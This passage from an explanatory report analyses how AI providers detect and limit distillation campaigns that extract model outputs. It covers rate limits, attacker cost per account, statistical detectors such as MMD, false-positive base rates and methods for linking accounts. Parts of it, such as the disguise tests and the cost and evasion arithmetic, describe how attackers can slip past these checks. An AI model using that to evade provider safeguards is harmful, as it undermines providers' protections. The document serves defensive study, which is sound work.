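The per-minute limits are far too loose to stop a campaign. A customer in Anthropic's Scale tier can receive 2,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each per minute, or 2.88 million a day. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts to make nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would almost have fitted within one such customer's limits.

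The monthly caps are much tighter. At the Opus 5.5 price of 2.1 cents for a short question with a 1,000-token answer, a customer in the Start tier can buy about 23,800 exchanges before reaching the $500 cap. At full speed, that takes an hour, and the customer must then wait until the first of the next month or persuade Anthropic to raise the cap. Sustaining 3 million exchanges a day for a month would take about 3,800 Start organisations. That is close to the number of accounts Alibaba was running, though Anthropic has not said what kind of accounts they were.

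A monthly cap also hurts an honest start-up whose product becomes popular mid-month. Its service stops until somebody approves a higher limit, and it may lose new customers in the meantime.

Strict limits make the most sense for new accounts, because a provider knows least about them and most campaigns depend on a steady supply of them. Anthropic says it holds some new organisations below the standard limits to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises the limits automatically as they build up a history. Lower limits are a small inconvenience for most honest newcomers, who are still testing and need little capacity. An attacker has to wait, or spend time and money making an account look established.

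OpenAI's thresholds are easier to pass. Someone who buys $500 of credit reaches the highest tier, with a ceiling of $200,000, and can still spend that credit on the model. The rule therefore costs an attacker nothing extra, though they need $500 up front unless they have a stolen card. A waiting period would be harder to get around than a payment requirement, at least for attackers who lose their accounts quickly.

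Neither approach helps when the attacker steals an established account, because the stolen key comes with its owner's tier. One of Jet Night's suppliers ran up charges of $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a thief would hit a $200,000 cap after 96 minutes and a $500 cap after 14 seconds. Owners who need far less than their tier allows can set a lower limit. At Anthropic, they can also set separate limits for each workspace, a subdivision of the organisation, so that a key leaked from one project cannot use up the other projects' budgets.

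### Five-hour and weekly limits on subscriptions

Flat-fee subscriptions need different limits. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly caps on its paid plans, on top of a limit that already reset every five hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic estimated that the caps would affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers. One of those subscribers had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

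Anthropic gave several reasons for its weekly cap, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits devs call foul*, including that some subscribers broke its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, and that others strained the system by running its coding tool around the clock. Many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing ordinary heavy users for the conduct of a few. The complaint had some merit, since a weekly cap treats resellers and legitimate heavy users the same way.

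The caps were still generous. Anthropic told users of its largest plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-range model at the time. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could run one session nonstop and still have hours left for another. With the stronger Opus 4, the figure was 24 to 40 hours, about one person's working week. The Opus limit would have made the plan much less attractive to a group that wanted to share one login for the stronger model.

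Anthropic lets subscribers on its paid plans continue at standard API prices after they reach the cap. The cap therefore limits the discount more than the use. This is still a serious loss for resellers, because their business depends entirely on the discount.

Anthropic's current plans keep this structure. Max subscribers get five times the weekly allowance of the basic Pro plan, and Ultra subscribers get ten times. Both groups can use at most half of their allowance on Fable, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a separate weekly limit for that model. Anthropic doesn't say that it wants to prevent copying, but a tighter limit on the best model would have that effect, since rivals usually want to copy the best model most.

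The five-hour limit has changed more often. OpenAI dropped its own version for ChatGPT Plus on 13 July 2026 and restored it on 25 August, Notebookcheck reports. An OpenAI manager quoted by 9to5Mac said the limit spreads the load on the company's computers and stops casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance. He did not mention abuse. He also said that OpenAI's $100 and $200 plans would remain exempt from the limit for the coming months.

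On 30 October Anthropic removed the five-hour limit on its $200 Ultra plan, but only for verified accounts. Newer accounts can remain under the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, using factors such as account and payment history, and says it does this to prevent fraud and abuse, according to 林's *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026). Confirming a phone number is not enough to lift the limit.

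A short limit is sensible for new accounts. Suppose a plan allows 5,000 exchanges a week and the provider takes two hours to notice a fraudulent account. With only the weekly limit, the fraudster can use all 5,000 before the ban. An additional limit of 500 every five hours would hold them to 500. Once an account has a real payment history, the risk is lower and no longer justifies interrupting the customer's work.

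Competition, however, pushes providers to raise limits. In the same week, OpenAI doubled the allowances on several of its expensive plans, according to *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had raised the weekly limits in its coding tool by 50 per cent for three and a half months, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Such offers are good for subscribers, but they also let attackers extract more through each fraudulent subscription. If an allowance doubles, an attacker who had been using all of it needs only half as many accounts to extract the same amount.

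### The attacker's cost per exchange

The number of accounts a campaign needs is its daily target divided by the daily limit on each account. For 3 million exchanges a day:

3,000,000 ÷ 500 = 6,000 accounts

3,000,000 ÷ 50 = 60,000 accounts

A daily limit of 500 per account would not have stopped a campaign the size of Alibaba's, because attackers have already run pools of more than 20,000 accounts. With a daily limit of 50, the campaign would have needed about three times as many accounts as the largest reported pool.

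A limit of 500 requests a day would inconvenience few individuals. In *Just confused on usage in this new plan*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply apparently from its staff described one request every 90 seconds, day and night, or 960 a day, as highly exceptional even among the top 0.1 per cent of users. The writer suspected automation or a shared account, but the user insisted that he worked only from his home and office and had bought the expensive plan because he was a heavy user. A limit of 50 a day would disrupt ordinary work, since a programmer can send that many requests in a morning. For a business whose customers use the model through its app, either limit would be far too low.

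The number of accounts matters to the attacker mainly because each one costs something and eventually gets banned:

account cost per exchange = price of the account ÷ (exchanges per day × days until the ban)

The price includes everything needed to open or buy the account, such as a phone number or a virtual card. Any payment for the tokens themselves comes on top, but with a stolen key or free credit that part falls on someone else. Suppose an account costs $5 and makes 860 exchanges a day, as Alibaba's did. If it lasts 30 days, it yields 25,800 exchanges at 0.02 cents each, which is next to nothing. If the provider bans it after two hours, it yields

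860 × 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 72 exchanges,

at about 7 cents each. An honest customer pays 2.1 cents for a typical short exchange, so at that point the attacker is paying more than three times the list price.

The table extends the example. The $5 price and the times until the ban are assumptions. The last column gives the average number of new accounts a campaign would need each day to keep up 3 million exchanges.

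| How the account behaves | Time until the ban | Exchanges obtained | Account cost per 1,000 exchanges | New accounts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 a day at an even pace | 30 days | 25,800 | $0.19 | 116 |
| 860 a day at an even pace | 2 hours | 72 | $70 | 42,000 |
| 50 a day, the most its limit allows | 30 days | 1,500 | $3.33 | 2,000 |
| All of a 50-a-day limit at once | 2 hours | 50 | $100 | 60,000 |
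| Full speed until it reaches a $500 cap | 2 hours | 23,800 | $0.21 | 126 |

The last row shows why a fast ban is not enough. An attacker who expects to lose an account within two hours has no reason to spread out its requests. In Anthropic's Start tier, the account could make 400 exchanges a minute and reach the monthly cap in an hour. The ban would come too late to prevent any of this use, and the attacker's cost would be nearly as low as if the account had lasted a month. A provider gets the full benefit of quick detection only if new accounts can't do much in their first few hours. How quickly a provider can detect an account depends on which signs reveal it.

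A low limit without bans is also fairly weak. In the third row, the attacker pays $3.33 per thousand exchanges and is constrained more by time than by money. Low limits and fast bans are much more effective together than either is alone.

Everything in the table scales with the price of an account. For the account that lasts two hours at an even pace, the cost per exchange falls below the list price once accounts cost less than $1.50. If the attacker can open accounts for 10 cents each, an exchange costs 0.14 cents, about a fifteenth of the list price. If the attacker has to pay a stranger $20 to verify their identity for each account, as in the earlier example, an exchange costs 28 cents.

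Comparison with the list price can mislead, however, because Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories at any price. Some of them might be willing to pay 7 cents for an exchange that improves their next model. At that rate, 151 million exchanges would cost about $10.5 million, which a company of Alibaba's size could afford. Finding 42,000 working accounts every day might be harder for it than paying for them.

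Slow campaigns, by contrast, spread the price of each account over few exchanges. An account in Moonshot's relay made about six exchanges a day, so it would have made about 180 in 30 days. If the account cost $5, that adds 2.8 cents per exchange, which is more than the list price. Moonshot's accounts therefore either cost much less than $5, lasted longer than a month, or also carried other people's traffic.

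Rate limits and spending caps are most useful against attackers who need many answers and have to pay a significant amount for each account. They do little to stop someone who needs only a few hundred examples to train a model by distillation.

### One allowance for a linked group

The calculations so far give each account its own allowance, so an attacker can always get more by adding accounts. A provider can prevent this by giving accounts that appear to have the same operator one shared allowance. If Anthropic had linked all 3,500 of Alibaba's accounts and allowed the group 500 exchanges a day, the campaign would have shrunk from 3 million exchanges to 500. Opening another thousand accounts with the same payment details and network would not have raised the limit.

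The attacker then needs groups of accounts that look unrelated. At 500 exchanges a day per group, 3 million exchanges a day would take 6,000 groups, each with its own cards, devices, network addresses and habits. The price in the formula becomes the price of a convincing separate identity, which is likely to be much higher than the price of one more login. Even if the provider can link accounts only in groups of 20, an attacker who doesn't know what revealed the links needs 120,000 accounts instead of 6,000.

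Throttling a group of suspected accounts works better when the group includes more of the attacker's accounts. Khilar simulated a provider that throttled such a group in about half the weeks of a 12-week period, chosen at random. In some runs, the group included only about half of the attacker's 50 accounts. The campaign lost 40 per cent of its output if it dropped the blocked work, but it could instead move that work to the accounts the provider had missed. In a larger simulated population, the group included all 50, so the attacker had no other accounts to move the work to.

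Shared limits will also affect legitimate users. At the accuracy of Khilar's detector in the larger populations, they would have throttled about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each correct detection. Students in one university residence share a network, and a consultancy may pay for many separate accounts with one card. Limits are even harder to set for a routing service, because an allowance small enough to stop a distiller among its customers would cut off everyone else, while one large enough for all of them would leave the distiller plenty of room.

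A shared allowance can be less drastic than a ban in such cases. The provider could hold a suspected group together to the limits of one new account and let any member earn a separate allowance with a payment history or an identity check. An operator with 3,500 accounts would have to do this for each one, while a student in the group would lose some speed for a few days.

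## Detecting extraction in the traffic of one account

A provider needs a reason to suspect an account before slowing it down, banning it or grouping it with others. The easiest evidence to collect is the volume, timing and content of the account's own traffic.

### Signs of copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to monitor three things, all about volume: new accounts that go straight to maximum use, use out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large company. The signs Anthropic described in February are mostly about content. It looks for huge volumes in a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and material that would be especially valuable for training a model. It also has a detector for prompts that try to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic and Cursor have also raised round-the-clock activity, but in disputes with heavy subscribers,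 not in connection with distillation.

| Sign | Who gives it | An honest account that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum use from the first day | NSA, CISA and FBI | A company that has just moved its product from another provider |
| Heavy use for the price of the subscription | NSA, CISA and FBI | A programmer who runs several coding sessions all day |
| Traffic on the scale of a large company | NSA, CISA and FBI | A small app that has suddenly become popular |
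| Many variations on one prompt | Anthropic | A shop that puts the same instructions before every customer's question |
| Requests for reasoning | Anthropic | A mathematics tutor who wants worked solutions |
| Narrow subjects that are valuable for training | Anthropic | A software company that uses the model only for code |
| Activity day and night | Anthropic and Cursor | An automated service with customers in many time zones |

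The ratio of an account's usage value to its subscription fee is simple to calculate. At 2.1 cents per exchange, an account sending 860 exchanges a day, the average at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, would use about $542 worth of Opus 5.5 in a month. That is 27 times the fee for a $20 subscription, but less than three times the fee for a $200 subscription, a ratio many enthusiastic programmers would exceed. An account in Moonshot's relay, at six exchanges a day, would use less than $4 worth a month and look like a customer who uses less than they pay for.

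The content of an account's prompts can reveal extraction better than their volume. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. A tutor might occasionally want this, but few people need it for thousands of answers unless they are preparing training data. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which hardly any ordinary customer would request in bulk. Anthropic thinks these were for teaching DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects.

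### How a detector is built

A detector first turns an account's traffic into numbers. These can be features chosen by hand, such as the number of requests per day, the share of prompts with the same opening, and the longest pause between requests in a week. Investigators can understand these features and explain them to a customer, but an attacker who guesses which features are used can alter the traffic to change their values.

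The other way is to use text embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a small language model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "When does the 14:50 arrive?" and "What time will my train get in?" share almost no words, but their embeddings would be similar. A detector that uses embeddings can therefore recognise a request that has been reworded.

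The detector then needs a reference collection of traffic that the provider believes to be normal, and a score for how far an account departs from it. The provider must also choose a threshold above which the detector flags the account. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers. A person can review the flagged accounts and dismiss the mistakes, but this means reading customers' prompts, which the provider may not have under a zero data retention contract.

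PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was an early detector of this kind. It protected image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. For each new picture a user sent, PRADA measured how far it was from the most similar one that user had already sent. For ordinary users, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers at the time often made new queries by slightly altering old ones, which distorted the curve. In its original tests, PRADA detected every attack with no false alarms.

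This kind of detection works much less well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA's original method to language model queries. It flagged 51.6 per cent of normal users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, so an alarm did not help distinguish between them. SEAT, a 2021 detector that counts pairs of very similar queries, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of accounts in its original tests on images, but on text it flagged 14.3 per cent of normal users and only 15.0 per cent of attackers. Normal users of a language model often repeat themselves for good reasons, and a competent attacker draws questions from varied, natural text.

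### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Liu and colleagues propose comparing a whole batch of an account's queries with a batch of normal ones. Their test uses a statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to judge whether the two batches could plausibly have come from the same source.

The calculation starts with a similarity between two queries, *k*, which is 1 when their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the normal batch contains *m* queries, *x*, and the incoming batch contains *n* queries, *y*, then

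MMD² = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *k*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) − 2/(*mn*) × Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

The first two sums don't compare a query with itself. The formula adds the average similarity among the normal queries to the average similarity among the incoming ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches.

Suppose two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30. If an account's queries are as varied as everyone else's and cover the same subjects, their average similarity to one another and to normal queries will also be about 0.30, and the result is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If another account asks almost entirely about programming, its queries might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.25 to normal ones. The result is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, so the batch stands out even if each query is ordinary on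 its own.

To set the threshold, the researchers compared normal batches in 1,000 pairs and took the score that 95 per cent of the pairs fell below. They needed no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider rarely knows what the next campaign will look like. This threshold should flag about 5 per cent of normal batches, and it flagged 5.3 per cent when the researchers compared each incoming batch with a single normal one. When they averaged each incoming batch's score across comparisons with 20 normal batches, chance differences largely cancelled out and the rate fell to 0.3 per cent.

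The study used fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal medical queries came from real ChatGPT conversations, but the other normal queries came from standard research datasets of text such as film reviews and news stories. Each batch contained 1,500 queries. Some batches contained only attack queries, and others also included normal queries, which an attacker might add to avoid detection.

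The table gives the percentage of batches that each method flagged. For this comparison, the researchers adapted the older methods to use the same embeddings and batches. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query is from the centre of normal traffic.

| Method | All queries normal | 5% from an attacker | 10% from an attacker | All from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
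| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 77.8 |

MMD also flagged every batch in which a quarter or half of the queries came from an attacker. Mahalanobis distance found more of the attacks in which the attacker's share of queries was smallest, but it flagged one in seven normal batches. The MMD test also runs quickly. In one timed run, it scored 300 batches in less than seven minutes, including the time to compute the embeddings.

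The researchers then tried to evade their own test. They chose queries that resembled normal traffic and used the answers to train a student model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When attack queries made up 5 per cent of a batch, detection fell from 84 per cent to 70 or 78 per cent, depending on how they chose the queries. At 10 per cent or more, the test still detected every batch. The disguise also reduced the student's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. Guessing would score about 50, so the student lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Liu and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker might do better, for example by paraphrasing the queries or choosing from a larger pool.

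### What the test leaves open

The false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent is probably too optimistic for a real provider. In the study, the normal batches and the reference came from the same dataset, so the test compared film reviews with other film reviews. A real provider's customers include law firms, game studios and schools, and none of them sends a typical mix of queries. A law firm's queries would differ sharply from the average of all traffic, so the test would flag the firm even if it was not extracting anything. The provider could instead compare the firm's queries with those of other law firms, or with the firm's own queries from last month, but a new account has no past traffic and may not have said what business it is in.

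The 0.3 per cent rate is also based on only about six errors in 2,100 normal batches. Many of these batches probably shared queries, since the researchers drew them from the same pools. This evidence is enough to show that MMD makes far fewer mistakes than the older methods, but not enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, a difference that matters a great deal when a provider has millions of customers.

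Another weakness is that the reference has to be clean. When the researchers contaminated 1 per cent of it with attack queries, detection of the most diluted attacks fell from about 60 to 31 per cent. At 5 per cent, the test flagged 63 per cent of the normal batches, because traffic without attack queries now looked unusual. A provider that has served a campaign for months without noticing will have the attacker's queries in its records of normal use. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a small reference the provider trusts and controlling what is added later.

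The test uses only the text of the queries, not their timing or the model's answers. The study did not cover long conversations or sessions in which the model uses tools. Both are common in the campaigns against Claude, so the results are little evidence of how well the test would have worked on DeepSeek's relayed coding sessions.

### Anthropic's classifier

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes the company's new methods. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), they include a two-stage classifier for detecting attempts to retrieve Claude's protected reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

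Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages, in an earlier system against prompts that trick the model into breaking its rules. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate and expensive one. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers a second look, the cheap classifier can make many mistakes without users noticing. Suppose it wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest requests and the second classifier wrongly confirms 4 per cent of those. The final rate is

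0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent,

and the expensive classifier has to read only about one request in fifty. The missed attacks add up as well, however. If each stage catches 95 per cent of the attacks it sees, the two together catch about 90 per cent.

Anthropic's 0.1 per cent rate is almost certainly a share of requests, not of accounts. The classifier classifies requests, and Radar Digital describes the classifier's errors as permitted requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic also uses the rate to decide when it will charge for a blocked request, which would make little sense if the rate were a share of accounts.

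The difference is large for a busy customer. If one honest request in a thousand triggers a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance that a customer gets at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent after 100 requests, and

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent after 1,000 requests.

In practice the alarms are unlikely to be independent, because they will probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason, while most customers never trigger one. Either way, a provider that banned accounts after a single alarm would lose many good customers, so it makes sense that Anthropic reserves its stricter limits and bans for accounts that keep trying.

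The rate also applies only to attempts to extract reasoning. It does not measure how well Anthropic can recognise someone who collects ordinary answers to ordinary questions to train a model.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts in connection with distillation. Radar Digital writes that the bans often came less than two hours after a campaign began, while 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, says that some accounts were banned that quickly. Neither gives an average, and any average would leave out accounts that Anthropic never caught.

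A test that needs 1,500 queries can flag an account within two hours only if the account sends at least 750 an hour. An account that averages 860 exchanges a day takes 42 hours to send that many. One that sends 400 a minute, which Anthropic's Start tier allows for short exchanges, takes less than four minutes. The fastest bans of slower accounts are therefore probably based on other evidence, such as repeated attempts to extract reasoning or a link to an account that Anthropic had already closed.

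### Ten million accounts

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when nearly everyone it examines is honest. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real provider. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones:

20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000 correct flags

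9,980,000 × 0.001 = 9,980 wrong flags

About 64 per cent of the flagged accounts are abusive, so more than a third are honest, even though the detector flags only one honest account in a thousand. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The two higher false-positive rates are those of MMD and Mahalanobis distance on normal batches, applied here to accounts.

| Assumption | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
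|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18,000 | 9,980 | 64% |
| 0.3% of honest accounts flagged | 18,000 | 29,940 | 38% |
| 14.2% of honest accounts flagged | 18,000 | 1,417,160 | 1.3% |
| Only 2,000 abusive accounts | 1,800 | 9,998 | 15% |

The last row implies that if a provider drives attackers away, its detector becomes less trustworthy, even though the detector itself has not changed.

The number of honest customers wrongly flagged also depends on how often the provider runs the test. If it tests every account daily and each day's errors are independent, an honest account's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 30 days is about 3 per cent, up from 0.1 per cent for a single test, and about 295,000 honest customers are flagged. Real errors would tend to affect the same customers repeatedly, so the true number would be lower. A false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows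 whether it counts requests, batches or accounts, and over what period.

Human review can remove many of the wrong flags. Reviewing all 27,980 flags in the original example, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,700 hours, or a week's work for 117 people. If the reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the wrong flags and mistakenly dismissed 5 per cent of the correct ones, 17,100 abusive accounts and 998 honest ones would remain flagged, so 94 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Review is expensive, but acting on every flag without it would punish nearly ten thousand customers who have done nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues also call for human review before a provider acts against anyone.

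A provider can reduce reviewers' work by requiring two unrelated signs, such as repetitive prompts and usage worth far more than the subscription price, before sending an account for review. This only helps if honest customers rarely show both signs, but many do, because automated products tend to send many repetitive prompts.

### Honest benchmarks

Reviewers will find it especially hard to tell attackers from people who test models for a living. Someone measuring a new model's mathematical ability may open an account and send the more than 1,300 test problems in GSM8K as fast as the limits allow, using the same template for each and asking for the reasoning so that mistakes are easier to find. This traffic has at least four of the signs in the table above, and the person may then send nothing until the next model comes out. Attackers also turn up soon after a release, as MiniMax did within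 24 hours of one.

In the MMD study, the attack queries for one extraction method differed from the normal queries only in having a template around them. Both sets used questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension test. An honest evaluator who used that template would send exactly the text that the detector learned to flag, so no detector that uses only the queries could tell the evaluator from an attacker.

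An evaluator usually repeats a fixed set of questions, while someone collecting training data mostly wants new ones. A single run of GSM8K costs about $28 at 2.1 cents per exchange, so an account that has spent thousands of dollars on new problems needs another explanation. The provider could also look for questions from well-known public tests, but finding them would not prove that the customer is an evaluator, because many of these tests come with practice questions that are good training material. In doubtful cases, asking the customer may be quickest, since an evaluator with a published paper or an employer's website can answer easily.

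### Accounts that stay quiet

A low-volume account can take months to send enough queries for a large batch. At six exchanges a day, the rate in Moonshot's relay, it would take 250 days to send the 1,500 queries that Liu and colleagues used. With batches of 100 queries, which such an account sends in 17 days, the test still caught nearly every batch that came entirely from an attacker. But it was much worse at detecting batches that mixed an attacker's queries with other traffic, and proxy services mix extraction with their other customers' requests. When 5 per cent of the queries were the attacker's, the test caught 1.2 per cent of the smaller batches, compared with 74.4 per cent of the larger ones in the same set of trials. When 10 per cent were the attacker's, it caught 4.8 per cent of the smaller batches and 93.6 per cent of the larger ones.

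A longer wait would not help with a relay, whose batches look normal at any size because its customers' questions are genuine.

The provider can fill a large batch much sooner by pooling accounts: 250 accounts at six exchanges a day send 1,500 queries in a day. But pooling works only if the provider already has evidence that the accounts belong together. In the example with 10 million accounts, only 0.2 per cent are abusive. If the provider pooled accounts at random and all were equally active, a batch of 1,500 queries would contain about three from attackers, far below the 5 per cent at which the test begins to miss many attacks.

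## Linking accounts that belong to the same campaign

If a provider knows which accounts share an operator, it can test their traffic as one batch, apply a shared usage limit and act against all of them together. Account details and the content and timing of requests can each point to a common operator, but none proves extraction. An honest company may pay for ten accounts with one card, send the same template from each and run them all from one program. The provider therefore needs separate evidence of what the operator is doing.

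### Shared cards, devices and addresses

Investigators can draw the accounts as a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a detail. Accounts connected by a chain of lines form a group. In this invented example, the provider is looking at five accounts:

| Account | Payment card | Device | Network address | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Laptop 1 | Home 1 | Monday, 9:00 |
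| B | Card 1 | Laptop 2 | Home 2 | Monday, 9:02 |
| C | Card 2 | Laptop 2 | Home 3 | Monday, 9:04 |
| D | Card 3 | Laptop 3 | University | Monday, 9:06 |
| E | Card 4 | Laptop 4 | University | Last year |

Suppose accounts A and B share a payment card, and B and C share a laptop. All three then form a group, although A and C have nothing in common. Account D opened two minutes after C, which matches the timing of the other sign-ups. D may be the campaign's fourth account, or it may belong to a student who happened to sign up that morning. If the provider adds D to the group because of the timing, and then adds everyone on D's university network, the group also takes in account E and perhaps 4,000 other accounts. Even if a campaign ran 50 accounts from that network, about 99 per cent of the accounts in the group would belong to honest users.

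Giving rare details more weight prevents most of these errors. One rule gives each shared detail a weight of 1 divided by the number of accounts that have it, and joins two accounts only if the weights of their shared details add up to at least 0.1. A card on two accounts has a weight of 0.5, while the university's address has a weight of 0.00025. The rule keeps E out of the group, but it also leaves out D, which may belong there, and it would still join the accounts of a family of five who share a home connection.

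The conversations that Khilar used to simulate disguised campaigns identify users only by a scrambled network address, so several people behind one address look like a single busy account, and one person on a VPN may look like several accounts. Khilar suspects that this created some of the honest "bulk users" that made campaigns harder to pick out.

Rare shared details turn up in real cases. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and the dating-app studio sent its requests to Claude through a proxy server in the United States, whose address Anthropic published. Sign-up patterns can also help link accounts. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its schemes for students, security researchers and start-ups, so a burst of new accounts in one of these schemes is worth investigating, although the start of a university term would also cause a burst of student sign-ups.

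An operator can also leave few details that link its accounts. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types across several access routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Virtual cards and disposable email addresses helped disguise Alibaba's first pool. Investigators of cryptocurrency fraud face the same problem. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) explains that a payment graph works well when fraudulent wallets share a source of funds, but that the wallets can look unconnected once the money has passed through an exchange or another intermediary. The paper instead compares the wallets' behaviour by measuring how much better two transaction histories compress together than separately.

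Investigators can compare accounts on many behaviours, so some accounts will match by chance. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes measuring how far total activity in each period departs from a reference, and fixing that result before looking at which accounts took part. This prevents investigators from adjusting the measurement to fit accounts they already suspect.

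### Finding accounts that ask about the same things

Khilar's content monitor is for cases where the account details don't link the accounts to each other. It uses only the text of the queries, and every week it looks for a group of accounts whose queries depart from normal in the same direction.

The monitor begins by making a fingerprint of each account. It computes an embedding, φ(*x*), for every query *x* and applies about 300 random probes to it. A probe, ω, turns the embedding into an arrow on a dial, and similar queries give arrows that point in similar directions. The monitor then adds up the account's arrows for each probe:

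ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−*i* ω·φ(*x*))

The arrows for ten queries about one narrow subject point nearly the same way, so their sum has a length of almost 10. If the queries are about unrelated subjects, the arrows largely cancel out, and the sum has a length of about √10, or roughly 3. The sums for all the probes form the fingerprint.

Some subjects are always popular, so the monitor compares the account's fingerprint with normal traffic from the previous four weeks. It measures the account's deviation from normal by subtracting what the same number of typical queries would have produced, then rescaling the result so that ordinary variation counts equally in every direction. The four-week window moves forward each week to follow gradual changes in what people ask.

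The monitor next builds a matrix with one row and one column per account, where each entry measures how well two accounts' deviations agree. In the simplest matrix, the entry for two accounts that deviate in the same direction is the product of their deviations. Suppose ten campaign accounts each deviate by 4 units towards school mathematics, and one honest student deviates by 9 units towards chemistry. The campaign fills a block of ten rows and ten columns with 16s, while the student has a single entry of 81, where the account is compared with itself. The eigenvalue of each pattern measures its strength. It is 10 × 16 = 160 for the campaign and 81 for the student, so the monitor picks out the campaign.

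If ordinary questions make up half of the campaign's queries, its deviations shrink to 2 units, the 16s become 4s and the strength falls to 40, so the monitor picks out the student instead. Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, deletes each account's comparison with itself and scales every deviation to the same length, so that only the direction counts. It also removes any shift that all accounts share that week. In the example, the student's strength drops to 0 because no other account deviates towards chemistry. The campaign's strength is 9 with or without the ordinary questions because each of its ten accounts deviates in exactly the same direction as the other nine, though real accounts match much less closely.

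Finally, the monitor selects the smallest set of accounts that together carry half the weight of the strongest pattern, and scores it. The score is high if the accounts' queries concentrate on a broad subject but lack the near-duplicates that groups of honest users tend to send. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99 per cent of the scores from past weeks without a campaign. Khilar kept those weeks whole when setting the threshold, because shuffling accounts between weeks would have broken up the school classes and company teams that make honest traffic look coordinated.

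### A test on 17 new weeks

Khilar designed the monitor using one period of real ChatGPT conversations, then froze it and tested it once on 17 later weeks. The simulated campaigns again used 50 accounts with ordinary volumes. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the monitor raised an alarm, in groups of 64 to 252 accounts.

| What Khilar added to the honest traffic | Without hollowing | With hollowing |
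|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| A campaign of mathematics problems | 86 | 100 |
| The same campaign, half of it ordinary questions | 0 | 57 |
| Real users' questions, selected to favour mathematics | 0 | 4 |
| An honest mathematics benchmark run from ten accounts | 87 | 100 |
| The same benchmark run from three accounts | 88 | 34 |

Khilar caught plain campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks across all the test settings and versions of the monitor. Only the hollowed version with a single candidate group caught the half-ordinary campaigns, in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks. It reached 96 per cent when Khilar tested everyone active in a week, and 89 per cent with another embedding model. False alarms stayed near 2 per cent in the main test, about twice Khilar's target.

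The monitor detects any group of accounts that have moved to an unusual subject together. Like the single-account tests, it therefore flags honest benchmarks as campaigns, so an alarm can justify reviewing the accounts but not banning them.

An alarm also identifies only some of the campaign's accounts. In the earlier weeks, the version without hollowing flagged groups in which 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 15 in a campaign of 50.

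### The benign-coordination barrier

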